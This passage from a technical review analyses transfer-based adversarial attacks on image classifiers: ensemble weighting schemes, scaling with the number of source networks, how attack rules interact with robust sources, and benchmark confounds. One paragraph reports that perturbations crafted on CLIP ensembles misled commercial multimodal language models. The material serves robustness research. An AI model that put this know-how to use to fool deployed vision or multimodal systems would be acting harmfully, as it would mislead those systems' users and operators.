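The attacker first has to turn the outputs of $K$ networks into one loss. Wang and colleagues trace the oldest method, averaging the networks' probabilities, to the 2016 study *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. The inventors of the momentum attack added two others, averaging the logits and averaging the losses. For an untargeted attack, the three losses are

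$$-\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_y^{(k)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k z^{(k)},\, y\Big), \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k -\log p_y^{(k)} .$$

With only two labels, let network $k$'s margin $m_k$ be its correct logit minus its wrong one, and let $p_k$ be its probability for the correct label. Whether the attack averages probabilities, losses or logits, its gradient is a weighted sum of the directions $-\nabla_x m_k$, each of which lowers one network's margin. The weights are proportional to $p_k(1-p_k)$ for probabilities and $1-p_k$ for losses, and they are equal for logits.

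Suppose network A has a correct logit of 4 and a wrong logit of 0, and consider just two pixel values. The direction that lowers A's margin is $(1, -0.5)$, and the direction that lowers network B's margin is $(-0.2, 1)$. The table shows the sign step first when B's correct and wrong logits are 1 and 0, and then when they are −3 and 0, after the attack has fooled B.

| B's logits | The attack averages | Weight on A | Weight on B | Step for the two values |
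|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Probabilities | 8% | 92% | Down, up |
| 1 and 0 | Logits | 50% | 50% | Up, up |
| 1 and 0 | Losses | 6% | 94% | Down, up |
| −3 and 0 | Probabilities | 28% | 72% | Up, up |
| −3 and 0 | Logits | 50% | 50% | Up, up |
| −3 and 0 | Losses | 2% | 98% | Down, up |

The "up, up" step lowers both margins, while "down, up" lowers B's and raises A's. Averaging the losses therefore keeps lowering B's margin after B is already wrong and makes A harder to fool. Averaging probabilities has the same problem at first but shifts some weight to A once B's probability has fallen.

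In a targeted attack, the weights depend on the probability of the chosen label instead, so averaging losses favours the networks that the attack has not yet fooled. Averaging logits treats the networks alike in both cases, but the result depends on the scale of each network's logits. Multiplying all of network A's logits by 10 leaves its predicted labels unchanged but makes its gradient count ten times as much.

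### Why a shared direction transfers

A simple model shows why more sources should help. Suppose every network's input gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to each other. If the cosine between any two gradients is $\rho$, the cosine between the average of $K$ source gradients and the gradient of an unseen target is

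$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}} .$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, this gives a cosine of 0.10 with one source, 0.18 with four, 0.25 with 16 and 0.30 with 64. As sources are added, the individual parts of their gradients cancel more, but the cosine cannot exceed 0.32 because the target's gradient also has an individual part.

Using several sources helps less if they share something that the target lacks. If the cosine is 0.4 between any two sources and 0.1 between each source and the target, four sources together reach a cosine of only 0.13 with the target, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.16. Four CNNs used to attack a transformer may have this problem.

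Adding a source can make the attack worse. Suppose one source has a cosine of 0.5 with the target, a second has 0.1, and the cosine between the two sources is 0.1. Their average has a cosine of only 0.40 with the target, so the attacker would do better with the first source alone. When the target is hidden, it is hard for the attacker to know which source to leave out.

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) splits the error of a transferred attack into vulnerability and diversity, and finds a related trade-off in which improving one tends to worsen the other. An image that must fool very different networks has to meet more constraints within the same perturbation budget.

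### Does reweighting improve on the plain average?

Wang and colleagues average each attack's results over thirteen networks and defences. The ensemble attacks use four of these as sources, which inflates the advantage of using several sources. The reported average is 38.3% for momentum on ResNet-50 and 66.8% for the attack that takes a plain average over four CNNs. On the nine networks and defences that neither attack used as a source, the averages are 27.7% and 52.2%, so the gain falls from 28.5 points to 24.5.

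Using four sources also takes four gradients per step. Variance tuning averages 46.7% on the transformers with about 20 gradients per step from ResNet-50 alone, so gradients from other networks seem more useful than gradients from nearby points. But DEM reaches 65.3% on the same targets using several resized copies of the image on ResNet-50, so adding networks isn't always the best way to use extra gradients.

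Several methods try to improve on the plain average. The stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) takes extra steps on one randomly chosen network at a time and corrects each gradient by that network's earlier difference from the average. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient at the current image $x_t$, the corrected gradient of network $k$ at a nearby point $\tilde x$ is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_k(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_k(x_t) - \bar g\big) .$$

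At $\tilde x = x_t$ this equals $\bar g$ whichever network the attack chose. Away from $x_t$, it also includes information about the curvature of the chosen network's loss.

AdaEA adjusts each network's weight during the attack and reduces the differences between the networks' gradients. SMER perturbs the input using individual source networks in random order and sets their weights with reinforcement learning.

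The common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image near the best points of all the sources. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, give its objective for a targeted attack as

$$\min_x \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Big[\mathcal{L}(f_k(p_k), t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_k)^\top H_k (x - p_k)\Big],$$

where $p_k$ is the nearest point at which network $k$'s loss for the chosen label $t$ has a minimum, and $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives there. The second term is small if the minima are flat or close to the image. In one dimension, with a curvature of 4 and a distance of 0.5, it is 0.5. Halving the curvature brings it to 0.25, and halving the distance brings it to 0.125. CWA has one component for each of these, one that seeks flatness and one that encourages the networks' gradients to point the same way.

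Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are suboptimal and that SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER outperform the plain average. Their own results on the nine targets outside the source set don't support this:

| Attack on four CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.4% | 50.4% | 66.8% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% | 66.2% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% | 67.1% |
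| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 46.0% | 59.7% |

SVRE, AdaEA and SMER are all within two points of the plain average on both groups of targets. CWA does much worse on the transformers, although it fools three of its four sources on at least 99.9% of images.

Reweighting seems more useful when the sources differ more. Zheng and colleagues used five sources: an ordinary ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT, and a robust ResNet-50 and XCiT, a transformer. They tested the images on 31 other networks with a budget of 4/255. The baseline averages the logits and uses momentum. The last column gives results for targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255.

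| Attack | Ordinary CNNs | Ordinary transformers | Robust CNNs | Robust transformers | All 31 | All 31, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | 55.1% | 23.2% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.1% | 1.9% |
| SVRE | 48.2% | 19.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 26.6% | 8.4% |
| AdaEA | 53.8% | 20.9% | 21.6% | 19.7% | 31.6% | 21.2% |
| SMER | 58.5% | 24.3% | 21.8% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 11.3% |
| CWA | 59.6% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% | 34.5% | 19.5% |

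The transformer groups include related designs without attention, such as PoolFormer. AdaEA, SMER and CWA gain about five or six points on the robust targets and little or nothing elsewhere. Robust networks tend to have shorter input gradients, so the ordinary networks may dominate a plain average of logits and leave the robust sources with almost no influence. Reweighting could correct that. In the untargeted comparison, the baseline and CWA ran for 10 steps and the others for 200, so it isn't fully controlled. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because more steps made the momentum attack worse.

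*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) addresses the wide differences between CNN and transformer gradients. Its attack, NAMEA, separates the gradient in the image regions that the sources attend to from the gradient elsewhere, then merges the two. The paper reports average gains of 15.0% over AdaEA and 9.6% over SMER. Neither method clearly beats the plain average in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, so a comparison with that average would be more informative.

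### Making many sources from one

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so some attacks create variants of a single one. Ghost Networks switches off random units throughout the source network (dropout) and randomly changes the strength of its skip connections. Each random draw acts as a different network, and the attacker doesn't have to train any of them.

LGV (large geometric vicinity) continues training the source network with a high learning rate and saves copies of the weights along the way. The high rate keeps the weights moving, so the copies differ. The attack then uses the copies in random order, one per step.

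The More Bayesian Attack (MBA) fine-tunes the source once to estimate a posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights given the training data. It draws several networks from this distribution and raises their average loss. In principle, averaging should cancel quirks of a single training run but not quirks of the architecture, which all the networks share.

It is unclear from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues which sources these three attacks used. The caption to the results lists all four CNNs as sources for every attack, but the text describes each of the three as building its set from one network. The results fit the text for two of them. Ghost Networks fools Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of images and LGV on 80.6%, whereas every attack known to use Inception-v3 as a source fools it on at least 96%. MBA's 96.5% fits either description. The fair baseline for Ghost Networks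 and LGV is therefore probably momentum on ResNet-50 alone:

| Attack | Three other CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ResNet-50 only | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Ghost Networks | 66.5% | 24.7% | 34.5% |
| LGV | 91.2% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| MBA | 98.6% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

The transformer average for Ghost Networks may be too low, because its success rate on Swin looks like an error. That rate is 9.9%, below the 15.7% for plain I-FGSM, but on the other three transformers Ghost Networks beats momentum by an average of 8.6 points. The reported overall average also includes the Swin figure.

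MBA is the strongest ensemble attack in the benchmark. If it did use only ResNet-50, variants of one network can be more useful than three additional architectures. Part of the gain could come from the fine-tuning itself, because the results in the previous section show that retraining one source can greatly improve transfer. Comparing MBA with an attack on a single network drawn from the same posterior would test this.

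### Does querying the target help?

An attacker who can query the target could use its outputs to choose the weights of the source networks. Such an attack crafts an image with the current weights, queries the target with it, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reported that, in targeted attacks with 20 sources, this approach reached a 96% success rate on one target after 50 queries. The paper describes this as a 78% improvement over the first query, which used equal weights. Success also increased as the number of sources rose from 4 to 10 to 20.

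Such a gain doesn't show that the target's answers improved the weights, because 50 queries also give the attacker 50 chances to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the answers. Real attempts on the same photograph are not independent, but the comparison still needs a baseline with the same number of attempts.

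In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that refining the attack with queries brought little or no benefit. It never improved on the plain average, and it worked less well than checking each image against the target without changing the weights.

The choice of sources mattered more. Attacks transferred well from sources in the target's own family, but much less well from those in other families. Brau and colleagues point out that the original papers had used anywhere from 3 to 20 sources, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Robust targets remained difficult for all the attacks. The results concern existing methods for refining an ensemble, so a better use of queries may still be possible.

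### Success against the number of sources

Most ensemble attacks use only a few networks. Liu and colleagues used up to 64, chosen at random from a collection that included AlexNet, ResNets and several kinds of transformer. They crafted targeted images with CWA and random changes to the image's frequencies, using a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. They tested the images on seven versions of Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt that were not among the sources.

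They doubled the number of sources $T$ from 1 to 64 and fitted the success rate with

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C .$$

Each doubling of the number of sources therefore adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 1 source to 64 adds 30, but adding another 30 would take 4,096 sources in total. According to Liu and colleagues, $\alpha$ is the same for targets with the same architecture, while $C$ also depends on the chosen label and the attack's settings.

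The fit is rough. The mean squared errors, averaged over the targets for each of five labels, are between 0.0023 and 0.0040, so typical errors are about 5 to 6 points. Liu and colleagues report gains of over 30% on image classifiers. If those gains are in percentage points and spread over six doublings, the typical error could be as large as the gain from one doubling. With only 100 photographs and randomly chosen sources, the results also vary considerably when $T$ is small.

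The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because success rates cannot exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reach that limit so soon that Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see the trend. Their theory assumes that sources and targets are independent draws from one distribution of networks, which they acknowledge is not strictly true of networks downloaded from public libraries. The theory predicts how quickly the average loss should approach its best value, but the logarithmic curve comes only from the experiments.

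The curve also depends on how the attack combines gradients. When Liu and colleagues averaged up to 30 networks with ordinary momentum, the average gradient shrank almost to zero. They call this gradient conflict and suggest that the gradients of ordinary networks point in nearly random directions. SVRE and CWA avoided the problem. Ordinary momentum improved with more sources but did worse than both. The small average gradient cannot fully explain this gap, because the momentum rule rescales each gradient before adding it. A more likely cause is that the part of the gradient the networks share is too weak to determine most of the signs.

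This may explain why CWA does well here but poorly in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Conflict should matter more among dozens of networks than among four. The attacks' goals also differ. Liu and colleagues mostly tested targeted attacks, and in Zheng and colleagues' comparison CWA also did far better than the plain average on targeted attacks.

The sources don't have to be ordinary classifiers. Liu and colleagues used 12 versions of CLIP to move an image's representation towards that of a picture of a chosen object, then asked six commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe the altered image. Depending on the model and the object, the descriptions mentioned the chosen object in 42% to 99% of cases with a budget of 16/255, and in 16% to 75% with a budget of 8/255.

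### Diverse sources and flat maxima

Zheng and colleagues' bound on the target's risk, described earlier, suggests seeking flat maxima and choosing source networks that narrow the discrepancy with the target. To narrow it, they propose using networks with different weaknesses, namely ordinary and robust CNNs and transformers, and including several versions of each.

Their attack, DRAP, fine-tunes the five sources in the table above for 40 more epochs and saves each one after every epoch, which gives 200 networks. It attacks these networks one at a time and repeats RAP's search for the most harmful nearby change on each. RAP searches for one such change for the whole set, which can be a poor compromise if the networks have different weak points.

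DRAP's success rate averages 46.2% across the 31 targets, compared with 34.5% for CWA. But DRAP used 200 source networks and CWA used five. When Zheng and colleagues ran versions of RAP and CWA on the larger set, the two methods averaged 43.9% and 44.9%. DRAP averaged 43.6% without its search for flatness. Most of its lead therefore comes from the additional networks, and the search adds about 2.5 points. The search helps more on ordinary transformers, where removing it lowers the success rate from 42.6% to 36.3%.

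The bound gives no useful guarantee at this number of sources. One of its terms shrinks as networks are added but grows with the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 image and 200 networks, this term exceeds 11 if the radius of the flat region equals the perturbation budget, and a smaller radius makes it larger. When the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every possible loss satisfies a bound above 11. Getting this term below 1 would take more than 26,000 networks.

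SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, also raises the average, to 45.1%, without adding networks to the five original sources. It beats DRAP on the ordinary CNNs and transformers but does worse on the robust targets, such as the robust transformers (12.8% against 20.2%). Combining SIA with DRAP raises the average to 51.1%.

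## How much of an attack's strength comes from the rule, and how much from the source?

Separating the effect of the rule from that of the source requires varying both in the same experiment, as Li and colleagues did with ten source networks. The table compares plain I-FGSM with their five-technique rule (random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, DI, TI and look-ahead momentum). Both rules compute one gradient at each of 100 steps, so the second rule's strength does not come from extra gradients. Each figure is the average accuracy of the nine other networks at a budget of 8/255, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

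| Source | I-FGSM | Five-technique rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8% | 35.7% | 52.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3% | 33.6% | 54.7 |
| BEiT-B | 89.6% | 33.7% | 55.8 |
| ViT-B | 90.3% | 32.7% | 57.5 |
| DeiT-B | 90.3% | 36.6% | 53.7 |
| VGG-19 | 91.2% | 48.3% | 42.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 93.7% | 58.6% | 35.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 94.4% | 46.6% | 47.8 |
| Swin-B | 94.8% | 45.2% | 49.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5% | 53.0% | 42.5 |

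Switching from I-FGSM to the five-technique rule lowers the targets' accuracy by 52.1 points when the source is ResNet-50 and by 57.5 points when it is ViT-B. Switching the source from ResNet-50 to ViT-B raises accuracy by 2.5 points under I-FGSM but lowers it by 3.0 points under the five-technique rule. The difference between these two source effects, about 5.5 points, is the interaction between rule and source. If it were zero, an attacker could choose the rule and the source separately. The interaction is small compared with the effect of the rule, but it changes the best source from ResNet-50 under I-FGSM to ViT-B under the five-technique rule.

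The rule accounts for about 94% of the variance in the 20 accuracy figures, the source for 5% and the interaction between them for 2%. These shares depend on which rules are compared. Replacing the five-technique rule with look-ahead momentum alone lowers the rule's share to 29% and raises the source's to 69%. The source's architecture matters less than using a very good rule but more than adding momentum.

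Under both rules, the odds of an error (the share of misclassified images divided by the share of correct ones) are 2.9 times as high for the best source as for the worst. In percentage points, the sources' results span 7.7 points under I-FGSM and 25.9 points under the stronger, five-technique rule. Most of this difference comes from the percentage scale, because I-FGSM leaves every target average near 100%, where there is little room for the sources to differ.

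### The same targets for every source

No network in the table attacks itself, so part of the difference between two rows could come from the targets.

Li and colleagues' 15 additional networks provide a check, because they are the same for every source. On these targets, I-FGSM leaves an average accuracy of 90.0% from ResNet-50 and 93.2% from ViT-B. The five-technique rule leaves 52.4% and 42.1%. The interaction grows to 13.5 points, so the reversal between these two sources is not a side effect of the uneven target sets. (ConvNeXt-B is narrowly the best source under I-FGSM here, at 89.5%.)

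The reversal also appears on the original targets at a budget of 16/255, where ResNet-50 leads by 5.2 points under I-FGSM and ViT-B leads by 2.1 under the five-technique rule. With an L2 budget of 5, ResNet-50 stays ahead under both rules, but its lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.3.

### Gains that depend on the rest of the attack

LinBP, which passes the gradient through nonlinear units as if they were not there, interacts much more strongly with the rule. The table gives the average accuracy of the 15 additional networks with and without LinBP.

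| Source | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with LinBP | Five-technique rule | Five-technique rule with LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 78.8% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| VGG-19 | 91.1% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 56.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 96.4% | 98.0% | 55.5% | 93.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| ViT-B | 93.2% | 94.3% | 42.1% | 53.0% |
| DeiT-B | 93.7% | 94.4% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
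| BEiT-B | 92.7% | 95.0% | 42.3% | 54.8% |
| Swin-B | 95.9% | 96.7% | 48.7% | 74.0% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 95.9% | 97.1% | 67.4% | 89.8% |

With I-FGSM, LinBP helps on the three networks that use ReLUs (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3) and hurts on the seven that use smooth units. This pattern makes sense because LinBP was designed for ReLUs. With the five-technique rule, LinBP loses its 11-point gain on ResNet-50 and almost ruins the attack on EfficientNetV2.

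ConvNeXt-B differs from the other networks with smooth units, and it is unclear why. With ConvNeXt-B as the source, LinBP makes the I-FGSM attack slightly weaker, so someone who tested it only with I-FGSM would have rejected it. But LinBP makes the five-technique attack much stronger, lowering accuracy on the nine original targets from 33.6% to 18.8%, one of the two best results in Li and colleagues' main comparison. Under the L2 budget, it lowers accuracy from 45.7% to 30.9%, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one setting.

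Other additions also overlap with the five-technique rule. NAA, a loss on intermediate layers that gives more weight to important features, is the best of the gradient-computation methods with I-FGSM steps, lowering average accuracy over the ten sources from 91.6% to 72.7%. Under the five-technique rule, it makes almost no difference (42.6% with it and 42.4% without). But SGM, which favours skip connections in the backward pass, strengthens the five-technique attack on all eight sources that support it, by 2.3 to 16.8 points on the additional networks. The largest gain is on Swin-B, which moves from fourth place among the sources to first.

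Adding an input transformation can strengthen an attack from one source and weaken it from another. When Li and colleagues added scaled copies (SI) to the five techniques, the nine targets' accuracy fell from 53.0% to 44.0% with EfficientNetV2 as the source, but rose from 35.7% to 42.9% with ResNet-50. The average over all ten sources changed by less than a percentage point. A researcher who developed rules only on ResNet-50 would leave scaling out, even though it strengthens the attack from EfficientNetV2.

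### Retraining the source

The ten sources differ mainly in architecture, and all had ordinary training or pretraining. If the attacker can also retrain the source, the source accounts for much more of the attack's strength. Every source in the next table is a version of ResNet-50, so the nine ordinary targets are the same in every row. The last two columns cover three adversarially trained targets: a ConvNeXt, a Swin and a ViT.

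| Version of ResNet-50 | Ordinary targets, I-FGSM | Ordinary targets, five-technique rule | Robust targets, I-FGSM | Robust targets, five-technique rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.8% | 35.7% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Adversarially trained (RFA) | 47.5% | 43.0% | 91.8% | 86.4% |
| Fine-tuned towards the data (DRA) | 48.6% | 51.1% | 91.4% | 88.3% |
| Weights collected at a high learning rate (LGV) | 74.8% | 31.8% | 95.3% | 93.3% |
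| Weights drawn from a posterior (MBA) | 63.4% | 27.1% | 95.2% | 93.0% |

On the ordinary targets, switching to the robust source lowers accuracy by 40.3 points under I-FGSM, not far short of the 52.1 points from changing the rule. The two gains are not additive, and making both changes leaves accuracy at 43.0%, a weaker attack than the five-technique rule on the original network. The interaction is 47.6 points, more than eight times the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

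DRA even gets slightly worse under the better rule. A likely reason is that the robust source and DRA already have smooth gradients, so averaging over altered copies smooths them less. LGV and MBA keep most of the benefit of the five techniques, and MBA with the five-technique rule is the strongest attack in the table on ordinary targets.

### Changing the target

Against the robust targets in the same table, the order is reversed, and the source matters more than the rule. The five-technique rule lowers their accuracy by 1.4 points when the source is the original ResNet-50. Replacing the source with the robust one lowers it by 3.7 points under I-FGSM. Making both changes lowers it by 9.2 points, so here the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones.

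Zhao and colleagues found a much sharper contrast at a budget of 16/255. The table gives DI and PGD success rates from three sources: an ordinary ResNet-50, the strongly robust RFA, and the second robust source, RFA2. The first column gives each target's error rate on unaltered images.

| Target | No attack | PGD, ordinary source | DI, ordinary source | PGD, RFA | PGD, RFA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
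| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| ViT | 5.3% | 21.2% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 62.0% | 24.8% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 85.5% | 62.7% | 93.9% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.1% | 69.4% | 43.8% |

The adversarially trained network already misclassifies 22.2% of the unaltered images, and PGD and DI from the ordinary source barely raise that error rate. RFA raises it by almost 40 points. Against DenseNet-121, however, DI beats RFA by more than 21 points. An attacker who knew only the DenseNet-121 results would therefore choose DI, which is ineffective against the adversarially trained network.

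Zhao and colleagues attribute RFA's success to its robust source, which makes the attack distort robust features. Even with a better rule, an ordinary source leads the attack to features that a robust target largely ignores. The source doesn't need exactly the same training as the target. RFA is trained with an L∞ budget, but on a defence trained with an L2 budget it still reaches 87.3%, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary source.

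PubDef is also trained on adversarial images, but they come from a set of public networks instead of from PubDef itself. In this table it behaves more like DenseNet-121 than like the other robust targets, with DI well ahead of RFA.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, changing the rule also helps much less against an adversarially trained network. With ResNet-50 as the source, replacing I-FGSM with GRA raises the success rate on Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 81.9%, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on the adversarially trained network. Much of that 39.7% is probably error that the network makes without any attack, because I-FGSM is unlikely to fool a robust network more often than it fools VGG-16 (36.5%).

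### When resizing helps or hurts

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) looked for the cause of one such interaction. They added DI to momentum attacks from two source networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The budget was 16/255, and the targets were four ordinary networks (Inception-v3, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B). DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary source and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained one. The title refers to the curves for the two sources, which move in opposite directions as the attacker applies DI more often.

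These rates include errors that the targets make on unaltered images. The contrast is larger if we count only the images that the targets classify correctly before the attack. DI then gains 18.0 points with the ordinary source and loses 12.1 with the robust one.

Jiang and Chen then kept the architecture and training method the same and varied only the budget of the adversarial training. These are the success rates on Swin-B:

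| Training budget of the source | Momentum | Momentum with DI | Effect of DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Training the source with a budget of 0.5/255 adds 47.2 points to the momentum attack, while DI adds 13.0 on the ordinary source. In this experiment, how the source is trained matters far more than whether DI is used. The training budget at which DI becomes harmful is less certain than it looks in the table. With ViT-B as the target, DI's effect is close to zero at budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255 and clearly negative only from 2/255 on.

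DI both resizes the image and moves it within its frame. Jiang and Chen tested resizing and movement separately and together on six source networks. They enlarged the images because shrinking adds padding, which gives the image room to move.

| Sources | Neither | Resizing only | Movement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

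With robust sources, resizing weakens attacks by 9.7 points, averaged over attacks with and without movement, while movement weakens them by 2.3. With ordinary sources, both strengthen attacks, and movement helps more. Someone with a robust source would therefore do best to use neither, though keeping only the movement would lose little.

Jiang and Chen's explanation is that resizing blurs the gradient, which removes noise but also turns the gradient away from its original direction. Suppose the useful part of an ordinary source's gradient has length 1 and the noise, at right angles to it, has length 2. The cosine between the gradient and the useful direction is then 0.45. If blurring halves the noise but also turns the useful part so that its cosine with its original direction is 0.9, the gradient's cosine with the useful direction rises to 0.64. For a robust source whose noise has length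 0.1, the same blurring lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.90.

Their measurements mostly fit this explanation. Averaging over 20 resized copies made the attack direction less variable on all six ordinary networks and more variable on eight of the nine robust ones. The ninth, trained with a budget of 8/255, doesn't fit. Its gradient is as noisy as an ordinary network's, so DI should help, but the attack does 6.6 points worse with DI. Jiang and Chen therefore offer this only as a possible explanation.

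### A probe for the source

If gradient noise determines whether DI helps, an attacker could measure it in advance. The probe compares the input gradient at the original image with the gradients at five nearby points:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y),\; \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x+\xi_k), y)\big),$$

where LGC stands for local gradient consistency and the noise $\xi_k$ changes each pixel value by at most 1/255. A value near 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction. The ordinary ImageNet networks scored between 0.36 and 0.90, and most robust ones scored at least 0.98. Jiang and Chen turn DI off when the average is above 0.92.

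They fixed this threshold and wrote down their predictions before attacking from seven new ImageNet sources. The probe correctly predicted the direction of DI's effect for all seven, although for one robust source the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels, the probe was right for only three of seven sources. DI changed the success rate there by at most 1.5 points, so a wrong prediction matters little.

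An attacker who knows how the source network was trained may not need the probe. The probe and the simple rule of turning DI off for adversarially trained sources were each right for 21 of 27 combinations of network and dataset. The probe could still be useful for a downloaded network whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen did not test this.

These results apply only to DI on sources with L∞ adversarial training. The effect may also depend on the target. On CIFAR-10, DI weakened attacks from one robust source by 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 but made no real difference against an adversarially trained target. The five-technique rule of Li and colleagues includes DI but still slightly improves attacks from their robust source, so the other techniques may make up for the harm from DI's resizing. Removing DI from the rule would be a simple way to test this.

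### The budget can change the winner

The best pair of rule and source depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, Jiang and Chen's best attack uses the robust source without DI, which beats the ordinary source with DI by 17.4 points. At 4/255, the ordinary source with DI does better, with a success rate of 47.1% against 34.9%.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. At 8/255, I-FGSM from the robust source leaves the ordinary targets with 47.5% accuracy, while the five-technique rule on the original ResNet-50 leaves them with 35.7%. At 16/255, the accuracies are nearly equal, at 15.2% and 15.3%. A robust source therefore seems to benefit more from a larger budget. This is plausible because adversarial training removes the source's sensitivity to small changes, so an attack on it has to rely on features that take a larger change to alter.

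A source can also strengthen an attack by making it use more of its budget, as RFA does in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. This should matter less with Li and colleagues' 100 steps of 1/255, which add up to more than 12 times the 8/255 budget, than with ten steps that only just add up to the budget.

### Other confounds

Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different software libraries. Jiang and Chen's momentum attack from the robust source fools Swin-B on 68.6% of images with one library and 42.2% with another. With the ordinary source, the rates are 40.9% and 23.9%. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and pre-processing. The 26.4-point gap with the robust source is larger than most differences between published rules, so a success rate from one paper is a poor baseline for an attack in another.

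In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, DI takes 250 gradients per image and PGD takes 50. The comparison between DI and a robust source therefore favors DI, yet DI still fails against the adversarially trained target. Retraining the source also takes computation, which is large per image if the attacker alters only a few images and small if there are many. An attacker who downloads a robust network skips this step.

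Li and colleagues selected the five-technique rule because it left the ten networks in the main grid with the lowest average accuracy. They also tuned the settings of the other methods on those networks. This favours the five-technique rule somewhat over I-FGSM, which is another reason to prefer the results on the 15 additional networks.

**Target pre-processing.** A deployed ResNet-50 might enlarge an incoming image to 256 × 256 pixels and crop the middle 224 × 224. This shifts and blurs the perturbation, which slightly weakened I-FGSM in Li and colleagues' tests. DI and TI already average over resized or shifted copies of the image, so they may lose less, and tests without pre-processing could understate their advantage. Zhao and colleagues treat pre-processing as a defence, and outside their defence tests they feed the altered images directly to the targets.

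**Rounding.** Image files store brightness in whole steps, so saving an altered image can move each value by up to half a step. This hardly matters for signed attacks with the usual budgets. If the original values are whole numbers, attack steps of 1/255 or 2/255 keep them whole. Ten full attack steps of 1.6/255, each up or down, change a value by a multiple of 3.2/255, and rounding then moves it by at most 0.4 of a brightness step. Zhao and colleagues mention keeping values whole as one reason for using the sign. Rounding is a greater risk for L2 attacks, which may change many values by less than half a brightness step. Comparisons of signed and unsigned rules should therefore save and reload the images before testing them.

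### A comparison that would separate the two choices

For a given target $t$, the success rate of rule $r$ on source $s$ can be written as

$$a_{rst} = \mu_t + \alpha_{rt} + \beta_{st} + \gamma_{rst},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average over all pairs, $\alpha_{rt}$ is the effect of the rule, $\beta_{st}$ is the effect of the source and $\gamma_{rst}$ is their interaction. Estimating all of these takes a factorial experiment, one that tests every rule on every source.

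A small version could use four rules, made up of I-FGSM and one other technique, each with and without DI. The four sources could be a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, each with ordinary and with slight adversarial training on the same images. That makes 16 pairs of rule and source. Researchers should train each source at least three times from different random starting weights, because otherwise they cannot separate the effect of the type of training from the peculiarities of one network. With three trainings per source and budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, this comes to 144 attack runs.

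Every run should use the same number of gradients and the same set of images, all of which every target classifies correctly before the attack. The targets should include ordinary and robust networks from both families, and none should also serve as a source. Each target should keep its own pre-processing. Testing the finished images again, with every altered value moved to the edge of the budget, would show whether an attack did better because its direction was better or because its changes were larger.

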